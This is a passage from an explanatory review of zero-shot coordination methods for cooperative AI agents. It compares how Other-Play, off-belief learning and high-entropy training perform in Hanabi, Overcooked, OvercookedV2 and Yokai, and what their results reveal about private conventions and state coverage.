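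Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. This list is easy to give for Hanabi, because the colours can be rearranged in any way without changing the game. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that finding the symmetries of an arbitrary Dec-POMDP is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to determine whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. For a task of realistic size, the network representing it would be too large to write down.

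In practice, designers guess which symmetries matter. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) used a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The symmetries depend on each kitchen's layout, so they could not write one list for the whole game and shuffled only the ingredients in the recipes. For Yokai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues shuffled the colours and rotated the board by quarter turns, but left out mirror images, which also preserve the rules. When the list is incomplete, agents can still develop private habits, such as always gathering one colour in the same corner. The Yokai agents averaged 2.1 points in cross-play when the program shuffled only the colours, and 4.8 when it also rotated the board.

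#### Learning the symmetries instead

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) tried to do without a list of the game's symmetries. They required only that a relabelling turn any of the best self-play policies into another equally good one. Every true symmetry meets this condition, but so do some relabellings that change the game's rules.

In Hanabi, each of their agents first trained six ordinary self-play policies. It then picked two actions at random and swapped them. A neural network learned to alter what the policies observed so that they still scored well despite the swap. After trying 64 swaps, the agent kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score and used them the way Other-Play uses colours. These are the two-player results, with five agents in each group:

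| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With all 120 colour relabellings | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Eleven approximate relabellings did far better than the complete list of true ones. Most of the differences between separate runs in this experiment apparently had little to do with colour names. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the learned relabellings, because Other-Play was built on a weak base here and had scored far higher when built on SAD.

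Forkel and colleagues, who share two co-authors with the study, note that the learned relabellings are only approximate and that the procedure may miss some true symmetries. Muglich and colleagues add that success depends heavily on the policies the agent starts from. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, the method raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so most of the gap closed because the agents became much worse at playing with their own copies.

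Defenders have a better answer in high-entropy training, which needs neither a list nor a simulator that can start in the middle of a game. But it still needs a simulator of some kind. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained their Yokai agents for a billion steps each, which is too many for a robot to practise in a real home, so somebody has to know the rules of the task well enough to write a program that imitates it.

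### One move at a time

A player in two-player Hanabi has at most 20 actions to choose from: five cards to play, five to discard, five colours to name and five ranks to name. The belief network in off-belief learning only has to fill in the player's own five cards to complete an imagined position. Yokai has between 1,000 and 3,000 actions, depending on the version. An agent in Yokai has to keep track of what it believes about each card as both players move the cards around, and decide when the team knows enough to end the game.

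Off-belief learning also relies on players taking turns. As the previous section explained, designers can impose an artificial order on simultaneous moves, but Muglich and colleagues give a game in which this does not help. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of three identical levers and try to match. After the first round, each sees what the other did. Sensible strangers can always match in the second round. If they matched the first time, they repeat their choice, and if they pulled different levers, both switch to the one neither has pulled. Other-Play finds this solution. An off-belief agent assumes that its partner pulls at random, so every lever looks equally good and it pulls at random too.

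Hanabi barely involves timing or movement. In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks with the same plan can still reach the stove a step apart, and Gessler and colleagues argue that such differences put agents in situations they never met in training. They report that when a person playing with published Overcooked agents leaves plates on several counters, the agents may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down. The agents fail because their training didn't prepare them for a slightly untidy kitchen, not because anyone misread a convention.

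This casts doubt on the diagnosis as well as the algorithms. If most failures in physical tasks come from unfamiliar situations, a method that removes private conventions addresses only a minor cause. Unfamiliar situations also cause failures in Hanabi, as the k-level agents that misjudged fatal plays showed, but they have fewer chances to arise in a game with 20 actions and no movement.

Defenders can reply that only off-belief learning requires players to take turns. Other-Play and high-entropy training both solved the three-action game, where the players move at the same time. A designer can also divide continuous time into short steps, as Overcooked does. But the theorem behind high-entropy training covers only finitely many actions and situations, and shorter steps give the agent more situations to learn.

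### Colours of equal worth

Other-Play depends most on Hanabi's colours being interchangeable. Suppose each card on the red stack were worth two points and every other card still one. Swapping red and blue would change the rewards, so it would no longer be a symmetry. The other four colours could still be swapped with one another, which leaves $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ of the 120 relabellings, all of which keep red as red for both players.

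Agents could then base any convention on red. One training run might produce the rule "a red hint means play your first card", and another "a red hint means discard your first card". Either rule would work as well in training as it does in self-play, because the shuffling would leave red unchanged. If all five colours had different values, no colours could be swapped, and Other-Play would be ordinary self-play. Making red cards worth 1.01 points would remove as many symmetries as making them worth 2, although a human stranger would hardly notice the extra 0.01.

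A colour that stands out also gives strangers something to agree on. Other-Play solved the ten-lever game only because one lever was worth 0.9 and the rest were worth 1. Similarly, two newcomers might both hint red cards first if red cards were worth more. But Other-Play does not distinguish this sensible habit from the rule about first cards.

A designer could ignore the difference and shuffle all five colours anyway. This would do almost no harm with red at 1.01, but with red at 2 it would hide from the agents which stack they should build first.

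Muglich and colleagues worked through a small case of this kind, a version of the pet game with unequal rewards. A correct guess of "cat" earns 10 and a correct guess of "dog" earns 11. Switching the light on adds 0.01, and removing the barrier subtracts 5. These differences leave the game with no symmetries, so agents trained with Other-Play go back to inventing light codes. A code earns about 10.5 with a partner who shares it and about −10 with one who uses the opposite code. Removing the barrier earns $10.5 - 5 = 5.5$ with any partner. The learned relabellings include one that swaps the two light codes, and agents trained with them chose to remove the barrier.

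The critics' point about unequal colours is strong against Other-Play but weak against the newer methods that followed it. A level-1 off-belief agent interprets hints literally, whatever the colours are worth, and the high-entropy theorem does not assume that the game has any symmetries.

#### Several best answers

Other-Play can produce incompatible agents even with a complete list of symmetries. The proof that it is the best method for designers who share no labels relies on an unstated assumption that each game has only one best policy under Other-Play. Treutlein and colleagues found this gap when they defined the problem precisely. In their version, each designer receives a copy of the game with randomly chosen names for everything, trains a team on it and keeps one member. The researcher then translates the agents back to a common set of names and pairs them.

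The counterexample has two identical levers and two rounds. Matching earns 1 point, failing to match loses 1, and the players see each other's first pull. No rule that ignores the levers' labels can help in the first round, so both players pull at random, match half the time and average 0. If they fail to match, they pull at random again and still average 0. If they match, they can match again either by both repeating the same lever or by both switching to the other one.

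Both plans give an average total of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.5$ and are optimal under Other-Play. When a repeater meets a switcher, they always miss after a match, so their average total is −0.5. If half the training runs produce each kind, the average across random pairs is 0, the same as pulling levers at random throughout. Shuffling the names cannot separate the two plans, because "the lever we just used" means the same thing under any names. The tie depends on a small detail of the game, the number of levers. A third lever would remove it, because a pair that had matched would then have two untouched levers and no obvious one to switch to.

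In experiments, training did produce both plans, and they clashed. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same flaw may explain part of the eight-point gap that plain Other-Play left in Hanabi.

Treutlein and colleagues also found a fix, then argued against it. Each designer trains up to 32 policies and feeds the games they produce into a neural network with random weights, which gives every policy a number. The designer keeps the policy with the highest number. Designers who build the network from the same random seed tend to pick the same plan. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this method is optimal for the problem as they defined it. But agreeing on a random seed is no more principled than agreeing that blue means "play your first card". They concluded that the formal problem poorly described what researchers wanted.

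Their second game is a clearer example. It gives one player an extra task in a third round, which has no bearing on the first two. The task makes the players distinguishable, and Other-Play uses this difference to decide which player changes levers after a failed first round and which stays put. Nothing about the levers makes that player the natural one to switch, and two human strangers would do better to pull at random again. Tie-breaking can't fix this, because no policy that is optimal under Other-Play pulls at random again.

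Treutlein and colleagues proposed that designers instead share only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or code. They admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Wolski and colleagues adopted this version of the problem when they compared implementations of Other-Play.

#### The labels people use

People often coordinate using the labels that Other-Play throws away. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people who had lost each other in New York should meet. They couldn't choose a place from the map alone, but both might think of the same landmark because they know that everyone knows it. Hu and colleagues discuss this example in the Other-Play paper but set it aside because the designers they consider share no such background. Treutlein and colleagues do the same.

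Two people in front of the ten levers might both pull the leftmost one and earn 1 point. Paired with either of them, an Other-Play agent would pull the 0.9 lever and earn nothing. Its choice is sensible only if its partner reasons the same way. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained to do its best with a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine levers worth 1.

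Much of this drawback doesn't show up in Hanabi because the game's colours are arbitrary to people too. On a road, red means stop and everyone knows which side to drive on. An agent that treated such facts as arbitrary labels would discard the most useful thing it knew about its partners.

The restriction is deliberate, because Treutlein and colleagues want to find general principles behind the way people coordinate, without copying human habits task by task. They also allow that designers might share natural biases, such as a preference for simple plans, which would favour repeating a lever over switching. The goal seems fair, but an agent built on those principles alone lacks the knowledge of human habits that any adult partner has. A designer would have to add it from records of human behaviour or some other source.

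### A score that everyone shares

Hanabi players never have to work out what their partners want. When Ann told Ben that his new card was a 3, he could guess why because he knew her goal. If she had cared only about finishing the green stack, the hint would have told him much less. None of the three methods prepares an agent to work out a partner's goal, because each trains the agent to raise one known score and assumes that the partner is trying to raise it too. Even the definition of a symmetry refers to that score.

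In their paper on off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues explain that when a level-2 agent sees its partner pass up an action that looks useful, it infers that the partner knows a reason against it. This is a good inference in Hanabi, but it can fail in a shared kitchen. The partner may leave the onions alone because they dislike onions, and the agent would mistakenly conclude that something was wrong with the food.

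People who agree on a task may also prefer different ways of doing it. Two drivers at a narrow bridge both want to avoid a crash, but each would like the other to wait. Treutlein and colleagues mention conflicting preferences as an added difficulty that fully cooperative games leave out. Hu and colleagues left games with opposed or partly opposed interests to later work.

Defenders usually argue that a shared score isolates the problem of coordination. They can also point out that a Dec-POMDP allows some uncertainty about goals. In OvercookedV2, for instance, sometimes only one cook can see which dish the team has to make, and the other has to find out. But the designer chose the possible dishes in advance, and both cooks earn the same reward for the same dish. It is harder to coordinate with a person whose wishes nobody has listed in advance.

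### Hints that cannot be false

An off-belief agent can ignore its partner's intentions and still learn from a hint only because Hanabi's rules require hints to be true.

Suppose players could name any colour for any card. A random partner would then say "green" as often about a red card as about a green one. With no other cards in view, a given card has a one in five chance of being green. A truthful hint of "green" would make that certain, but a random one would leave the chance unchanged. A level-1 agent would therefore learn nothing from hints. In the actual game, most of its nearly 21 points come from cards it knows from hints.

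Higher levels would not fix this. If level-1 agents ignore hints, they earn no more from giving a true hint than a false one, so a level-2 agent that assumes a level-1 partner would have no reason to believe its hints. The light bulb in the pet game has the same weakness. Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran into a related difficulty in Yokai, where a hint card can show several colours and a player may place it on a card that has none of them, so their belief network had to treat hints as unreliable evidence.

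One remedy is to replace the random reference policy with a partner who always hints truthfully, which would make hints informative again. Hu and colleagues compare their method with the Rational Speech Acts framework, a model of human conversation that begins with a listener who takes statements literally. People are honest often enough for that to be a reasonable start. But the designers would then have to agree on what the words mean, and shared meanings are the kind of label that zero-shot coordination forbids.

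Hanabi players also cannot use natural language. A player can choose among ten messages and cannot ask a question, correct a misunderstanding or suggest a plan. Chirra and colleagues give the example of a casual soccer match, where strangers agree on who will play in goal before they start. Hanabi is harder than ordinary work in this respect, because people at work can often replace a difficult inference with a short conversation. An agent that is poor at reading hints might still be a good colleague if it could ask what its partner meant.

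### Overfitting to one game

Gessler and colleagues object more broadly to the field's reliance on Hanabi. They argue that the game is disconnected from real tasks, takes a lot of compute to train on, and is hard to learn from because observers struggle to see why an agent acted as it did. It also combines several difficulties that are hard to study separately. They warn of "community-wide overfitting", in which a whole field tunes its methods to one test.

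Methods can become fitted to Hanabi even if nobody puts knowledge of the game into an algorithm, because researchers also choose which ideas to keep. Hu and colleagues dropped several approaches after seeing low cross-play scores in Hanabi. If many groups do this for years, the surviving methods will tend to suit Hanabi, even if their equations look general. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found a sign of this in Yokai, where Other-Play performed best of three methods after being the weakest of them in Hanabi.

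The gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi has almost closed, so the game has also become too easy to be useful for ranking new methods. This would be a reason to look for another test even if Hanabi were perfectly representative.

The two sides include some of the same researchers. Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, co-wrote the paper that proposed Hanabi as a benchmark and the papers that introduced Other-Play and off-belief learning. He is also a co-author of the papers by Treutlein, Gessler, Ruhdorfer and their colleagues. Five of the six people who wrote *OvercookedV2* also worked on *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which calls Hanabi a "solid testbed" for human-AI coordination because of its hidden information, limited communication and demand for reasoning about other minds. The two positions are compatible if Hanabi is one good test among several.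 Gessler and colleagues likewise don't want researchers to rely on their own game alone.

Criticism from people who built the methods deserves some weight, because they know where the methods are fragile and gain little from belittling their own work. But a paper that introduces a new benchmark seems more valuable if the old one is no longer useful. Because the builders and critics overlap, much of the evidence for both views also comes from one research group and its collaborators, so there are fewer independent judgements than papers.

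### What each side predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about tasks other than Hanabi:

| | If Hanabi's lessons carry over | If Hanabi is unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Self-play agents still clash with strangers after training has covered the situations that strangers create | Most failures disappear once agents have met those situations |
| Algorithms | The same methods raise scores with strangers, in roughly the same order and with little adaptation | The gains shrink, the order changes, and each method fails where a feature it needs is missing |
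| Tests | The methods with the best cross-play scores also work best with people | People do best with agents that cross-play ranks lower |

Researchers could also test the critics' account of the algorithms within Hanabi by changing one rule at a time. If red cards were worth twice as much as other cards, Other-Play agents should start to disagree about red hints, but off-belief agents with a random reference policy should not. If players could give false hints, level-1 off-belief agents should lose most of their 21 points. If the agents kept those points, the critics would be wrong about what makes off-belief learning work.

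## Do the methods work in Overcooked and Yokai?

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a restaurant kitchen together. Researchers use a simplified version with two cooks on a small grid. To make onion soup, the cooks carry onions from a dispenser to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and take it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks the same reward. Both can see the whole kitchen, so neither has hidden information to pass on.

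Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced this version in 2019, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Their self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a program that imitated human players. A trial with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues argued that self-play teaches an agent to expect a partner who is optimal or similar to itself. This was early evidence, from a game without hints or hidden cards, that self-play agents fail with strangers outside Hanabi too. It is less clear whether private conventions cause the failure.

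### Conventions or unfamiliar situations

An agent has poor state coverage if its training included few of the situations that arise with new partners. The original Overcooked makes this likely because every game in a given kitchen starts from the same position and the rules involve no randomness. Two agents can therefore learn a nearly fixed series of moves that can fail if a new partner is one step late.

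Gessler and colleagues measured how much this mattered. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in each of five kitchens. They then trained ten more, but at regular intervals they paired these agents in every combination and saved every tenth position from the resulting games. Each agent went on practising with copies of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved position. No two different agents ever trained together, so they had no chance to work out a shared code. The gaps in this table come from unrounded scores:

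| Kitchen | Usual start: self-play / cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play / cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well together, probably because there are few good ways to play. Varied starts almost closed the gap in Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks and one has to hand ingredients to the other. In Counter Circuit, the largest kitchen, varied starts closed more than half of the gap and eliminated complete failures.

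Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage explains most of the gap and that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. That explanation fits Forced Coordination very well but fits Coordination Ring less well, because the 71-point gap that remained there is larger than Forced Coordination's initial gap. Gessler and colleagues suspect that Coordination Ring has two equally good strategies. The obvious candidates are walking clockwise and walking anticlockwise around its ring-shaped corridor, and choosing between them would be a convention, like driving on the left.

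The experiment is also more useful as a diagnosis than as a training method. The saved positions came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested together, so each agent had practised in situations its future partners create. A designer can't collect such positions for a partner who isn't known in advance. Sharing one pool of positions may also have led the agents to form similar habits, although they never trained together.

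#### The button game

A variant of the pet game distinguishes between the two explanations. Alice sees a cat or a dog and has to press one of several identical buttons. Each button is wired to two light bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered. The odd bulb lights up if the pet is, say, a cat, and the even one if it is a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the pet. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one scores −10.

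Bob can get the answer from the bulb's number whichever button Alice presses, so the two players don't need to agree on a convention. When Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, though, the players succeeded with the partners they had trained with and failed with partners from other pairs. An Alice who always presses button 3 lights only bulbs 5 and 6, so her Bob never learns what bulb 14 means. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

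In the original pet game, two agents with opposite light codes are wrong every time and score −10, whereas a Bob who has never seen bulb 14 averages 0 if he guesses at random. A score well below what a pair would get by guessing or doing nothing is therefore a sign of clashing conventions.

Other-Play would solve the button game too, because shuffling the buttons between games would eventually show Bob every bulb. A large bonus for randomness would do the same by making Alice try every button. So when either method raises cross-play scores, in Hanabi or elsewhere, the reason may be that agents lost their private conventions, saw more situations in training, or both.

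#### High-entropy training in the original kitchens

This ambiguity affects the best result for Hanabi's algorithms in Overcooked. Forkel and colleagues tried high-entropy training in the original kitchens, with 48 seeds for each entropy coefficient. Cross-play scores approached self-play scores as the coefficient rose. In some kitchens, cross-play kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, ten times the value that worked in two-player Hanabi. The earlier Overcooked studies they knew of had used coefficients no higher than 0.1.

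Self-play scores sometimes rose as well, whereas in Hanabi the larger bonus slightly lowered them. The agents were apparently finding better ways to cook as well as agreeing on one. Unlike the varied starts, the method needed no positions taken from future partners. This is good evidence that a method can carry over from a card game to a game about movement. But Gessler and colleagues attribute the gap it closed mainly to poor coverage, so the result is weaker evidence about whether high-entropy training removes conventions in Overcooked.

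#### Varying the partner or the kitchen

Researchers have also developed methods in Overcooked itself. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee et al., 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, which trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies of each at several stages of training. A final agent then learns to do as well as possible with all the saved copies, which include skilled agents with different habits and early ones that can barely cook.

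*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2023) adds a bonus for populations whose members behave differently from one another. All such methods depend on which partners the designer includes, and Chirra and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to build a population that covers the partners an agent will meet.

Another approach keeps a single training partner and varies the kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents across a huge number of computer-generated kitchens. An agent can't memorize a routine for a kitchen it will see only once, so it has to learn habits that work in general.

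Training with varied partners and training in varied kitchens both expose an agent to more of the game's states, and the original Overcooked mostly tests this state coverage. A good score there therefore doesn't show that a method can also handle incompatible conventions. Gessler and colleagues raise this concern about all earlier methods evaluated only in Overcooked.

### Kitchens with something to communicate

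OvercookedV2 is a version of Overcooked designed to make conventions matter. Cooks see only the squares near them, and their starting positions can be random. There are several ingredients, and the program picks a recipe at the start of each game. A sign shows the recipe, but in the new kitchens only one cook can see it. A team can lose points for a wrong delivery, so its score can fall below zero.

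The kitchens come in three types, each with a simple and a larger version. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the cook who can see the sign can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook for a few steps, but pressing it loses points. This is the pet game played over many steps, with the button in place of the barrier. Agents trained together avoid this penalty by inventing their own signal, such as leaving an ingredient on a particular counter.

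In the Test-time kitchens, which have no such button, both cooks find out whether a delivery was correct. Suppose there are two possible soups, and the informed cook puts a plate on the left-hand counter. The partner can't know what that means and has to guess which soup to deliver. If the guess was right, the pair now has a signal for that soup. If it was wrong, the plate must have meant the other one. Two strangers can set up a working code this way by risking one wrong delivery, provided that both adjust their behaviour to the result.

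In the Demo Cook kitchens, the cooks have neither the button nor the feedback, so the informed cook has to start making the right soup and let the partner see which ingredient went into the pot.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods. Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
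|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

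The negative scores are good evidence for the diagnosis. Two cooks who never moved would score 0, so agents at −81 must be actively doing the wrong thing. In recordings of the games, they put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, and partners who don't share the code either stall or repeatedly deliver the wrong soup. Varied starts, which had nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination, still left agents at −55 in Test-time Simple. Private conventions are therefore a problem in Overcooked too when one cook knows something the other needs. But the researchers designed these kitchens to make conventions matter, so the scores don't show how often such clashes would happen in ordinary shared work.

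Other-Play did better than ordinary self-play in all six kitchens, although some of the differences are tiny and the scores of individual pairs vary widely. Its agents averaged 142 across the kitchens when paired with their own copies and 15 when paired with one another. They kept about a tenth of their self-play score, whereas the best Other-Play agents in Hanabi kept more than nine tenths with partners from the same group. In the Grounded Coordination and Test-time kitchens, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from about −45 to about −5, so it stopped agents from making mistakes that lost points but didn't get them to cook anything useful together.

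A possible reason is that the shuffling leaves some codes intact. The program swapped the names of the recipe ingredients, so a fixed rule such as "an onion on the counter means tomato soup" would stop working. But "put the ingredient we need on the counter" and "put the one we don't need on the counter" both still work after any renaming. If there are two possible ingredients, either rule works perfectly when all the agents follow it, but agents following different rules always make the wrong soup. Treutlein and colleagues' agents faced the same kind of tie between repeating and switching levers. A person would almost certainly expect the ingredient on the counter to be the needed one, but nothing in Other-Play favours that rule.

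Varied starts gave the best result in Demo Cook Simple, scoring 112 against 47 for Other-Play. It is fairly clear there what an ingredient in the pot means, so the agents may have mainly needed experience with half-filled pots. Fictitious co-play had the highest cross-play score in the Grounded Coordination and Test-time kitchens, but it never scored more than 46. Its self-play scores were also low, possibly because the final agent never trains with a copy of itself, and Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population.

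Hu and colleagues had dropped population training after it did badly in Hanabi cross-play. Their version differed from fictitious co-play, and the scores here are poor in absolute terms, but this is still a small reason not to use one game to decide which ideas to keep.

Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in the Grounded Coordination kitchens, where its agents should learn to press the button, and to struggle in the Test-time kitchens. They did not run it, so their results lack the most direct test of whether the pet game's lesson holds in a kitchen.

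### Yokai

Yokai is closer to Hanabi than Overcooked is. It is a cooperative, turn-based card game with hidden colours and hint cards, so a method that does well in Hanabi should have a fair chance of doing well in Yokai. Players win by arranging face-down cards so that all the cards of each colour touch. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one of them, and then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. Players can no longer move or look at a card once it has a hint on it.

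The other players see which cards someone looks at but not the cards' colours. If Ann looks at two cards and then puts one next to the other, Ben can infer that they match. If he already knows that one of them is blue, he now knows that the other is blue too, without having looked at it.

A player may end the game before looking at any cards, and most of the points come from doing so. A winning team gets 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one turned over but not placed and 1 for each one placed correctly, and loses 1 for each one placed wrongly. The team gets nothing if the colours turn out not to be sorted.

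The standard test has two players, nine cards in three colours and four hint cards. Each hint card takes two turns to use, so a game lasts at most eight turns. Suppose a team has placed three hints correctly after six turns. Stopping now scores $5 + 3 = 8$ if the cards are sorted, while a win after using the last hint scores only 4. A player should therefore stop as soon as the cards are more likely than not to be sorted, even if playing on would guarantee a win. Stopping at the right time depends on reading the partner's moves correctly.

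#### What the agents scored

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents with the three Hanabi methods and with ordinary self-play, using twelve seeds for each, a billion steps of training and 5,000 test games. To separate coordination from memory, they let the agents keep seeing the colour of any card they had already looked at. These are the results for two players and nine cards:

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Early stops that won, self-play | Early stops that won, cross-play |
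|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
| High-entropy training | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 89% | 78% |

All three methods beat ordinary self-play with unfamiliar partners, so part of what worked in Hanabi carried over. But all three still left a large gap. With new partners, their agents stopped early less often and were wrong more often when they did.

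Five people who played 25 games in total averaged 5.7. They had no memory aid, and they won every game they ended early. With so few players, their average is only a rough guide. Each pair also played a practice game and then five scored games in a row, so the partners had time to get used to each other, whereas the agents in cross-play kept the same policy throughout. Without the memory aid, Other-Play agents scored 0, or 0.3 with a network better suited to remembering.

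Larger versions were harder, and ordinary self-play agents could not learn the full 16-card game. With three players and nine cards, self-play agents averaged 7.8 with copies of themselves and 0.2 with one another. Other-Play agents averaged 3.0 with copies of themselves and 1.2 with one another.

High-entropy agents averaged 0.9 in both tests with three players, so they had no gap. They ended the game on the first move and relied on the deal being sorted already by chance. This happens in 60 of the 1,680 ways to deal three colours onto nine squares, or one deal in 28. A three-player team that stops at once on such a deal gets the maximum of 25 points, which works out to an average of about 0.9 per game.

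#### Which part of the ranking changed

In two-player Hanabi, high-entropy training did best in cross-play, followed by off-belief learning and then Other-Play. In Yokai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that Other-Play did best, followed by high-entropy training and then off-belief learning.

This reversal is much better supported for off-belief learning than for high-entropy training. High-entropy training trailed Other-Play by 0.7 points in cross-play. The standard error, which measures how far an average would typically shift with a new set of seeds, was 0.8 for high-entropy training and 0.1 for Other-Play, so another twelve seeds could easily put high-entropy training ahead. Off-belief learning trailed Other-Play by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.3, and chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. In Hanabi, off-belief learning had been ahead by about two points.

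The methods also overlap more than their names suggest. The Other-Play agents trained with a randomness coefficient of 0.05, the value with which agents had solved two-player Hanabi without any shuffling. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues lowered it to 0.01, Other-Play's cross-play score fell from 4.8 to 1.1, and when they raised it to 0.08, the agents learned nothing. The winning method in Yokai therefore combined shuffling with a fairly large randomness bonus. The bonus alone was not enough, since ordinary self-play agents used the same coefficient of 0.05 and scored only 1.6. High-entropy training used a coefficient of 0.07 and a different setting for estimating future rewards.

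The collapse in three-player games is consistent with Forkel and colleagues' earlier suspicion that, in Yokai, the randomness agents need to agree with each other also makes them play poorly. A player who ends a game early takes a risk based on the partner's earlier moves, much like a player who accepts the penalty for removing the barrier in the pet game.

#### Supplying only some of the symmetries

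Other-Play's success depended on a symmetry that Hanabi does not have, the rotation of the board. To separate its effect from that of shuffling the colours, Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained agents with one kind of relabelling at a time:

| Relabelling in training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Colours only | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Rotations only | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Colours and rotations | 6.6 | 4.8 |

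All the measurable improvement came from rotation. Agents trained with colour shuffling alone had the best self-play score of any two-player group in the study, and they won every game they ended early with their own copies. But when paired with one another, they did hardly better than ordinary self-play agents. Colour shuffling prevented conventions such as putting blue cards in a certain corner, but not ones such as putting the first colour they found in the top left corner.

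A researcher who had learned from Hanabi that shuffling colours removes private conventions, and did only that in Yokai, would have concluded that Other-Play fails. The general principle did carry over, but applying it required noticing which labels the agents were using. That is easy on a small board and harder in a task with many kinds of regularity.

### Is off-belief learning at fault, or this version of it?

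Off-belief learning's fall from near-perfect to last is the most striking result in Yokai, but it comes from a single implementation, which Ruhdorfer and colleagues believe was the first beyond Hanabi and toy games. Results in Yokai also depend on programming details, since half of Wolski and colleagues' versions of Other-Play played badly even with copies of themselves.

The Yokai results suggest that training fell short of what off-belief learning can do in principle. Players take turns in Yokai, so the theorem about off-belief learning should apply, and level-1 agents should score the same in self-play and cross-play. They nearly did in Hanabi, but in Yokai they averaged 4.0 in self-play and 2.3 in cross-play. A gap that large means the networks were far from the exact solution.

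The agents also trained on less data. The long simulated turns used so much memory that the researchers ran 256 games in parallel instead of 1,024. Training lasted a billion steps per level, while Forkel and colleagues used ten billion for the first level in Hanabi and five billion for each later one. The belief network, which guesses the hidden colours, improved greatly after the first level and then stopped improving. Self-play scores rose slowly from level to level, but cross-play scores fluctuated between 2.1 and 2.8. Ruhdorfer and colleagues do not settle on a reason.

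However, the programmers clearly know the method. Ruhdorfer, Forkel, Bulling and Foerster worked on both studies, and their version of off-belief learning scored 24.30 in cross-play in Hanabi. The training curves in Yokai had also flattened, so training the same program for longer might not have helped.

The method itself is also likely to do worse in Yokai, because its first level learns from hints only if they are guaranteed to be true, and Yokai's are not. A level-1 agent therefore has to rely on the cards it has looked at itself. It averaged 4.0 when paired with its own copies, the same score a team gets by playing to the end with every hint correct. Missing information can explain this low self-play score, but not why agents with the same limitation disagree with one another. The game and the implementation probably both contributed.

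### Experiments that would settle it

The nine-card game is small enough to compute beliefs exactly, without a belief network. There are only 1,680 possible arrangements of colours, and everyone can see which cards each player has looked at, so a program can work out exactly what both players know in any arrangement. With a random reference policy, all arrangements consistent with the cards an agent has seen are equally likely. Researchers could train level-1 agents with this exact belief. If their gap disappeared, that would show the network had caused it.

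A second change, allowing a hint card only on a card whose colour it shows, would test the critics' explanation. Hints would then be reliable, as in Hanabi. If off-belief agents improved sharply while Other-Play agents performed the same, the truth of Hanabi's hints would be a large part of why the off-belief method succeeded there.

Neither experiment would show why strangers fail in Yokai. Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that the difficulty must lie in coordination, because agents that play well with their own copies have evidently learned the game. But the agents in Counter Circuit also played well with their own copies, and poor state coverage still caused more than half the gap there. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read card colours from an agent's internal state, and these were less accurate in cross-play. The agents may have misread an unfamiliar partner's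 moves, or the partner may have led them into situations unlike those in the self-play games used to train the classifiers.

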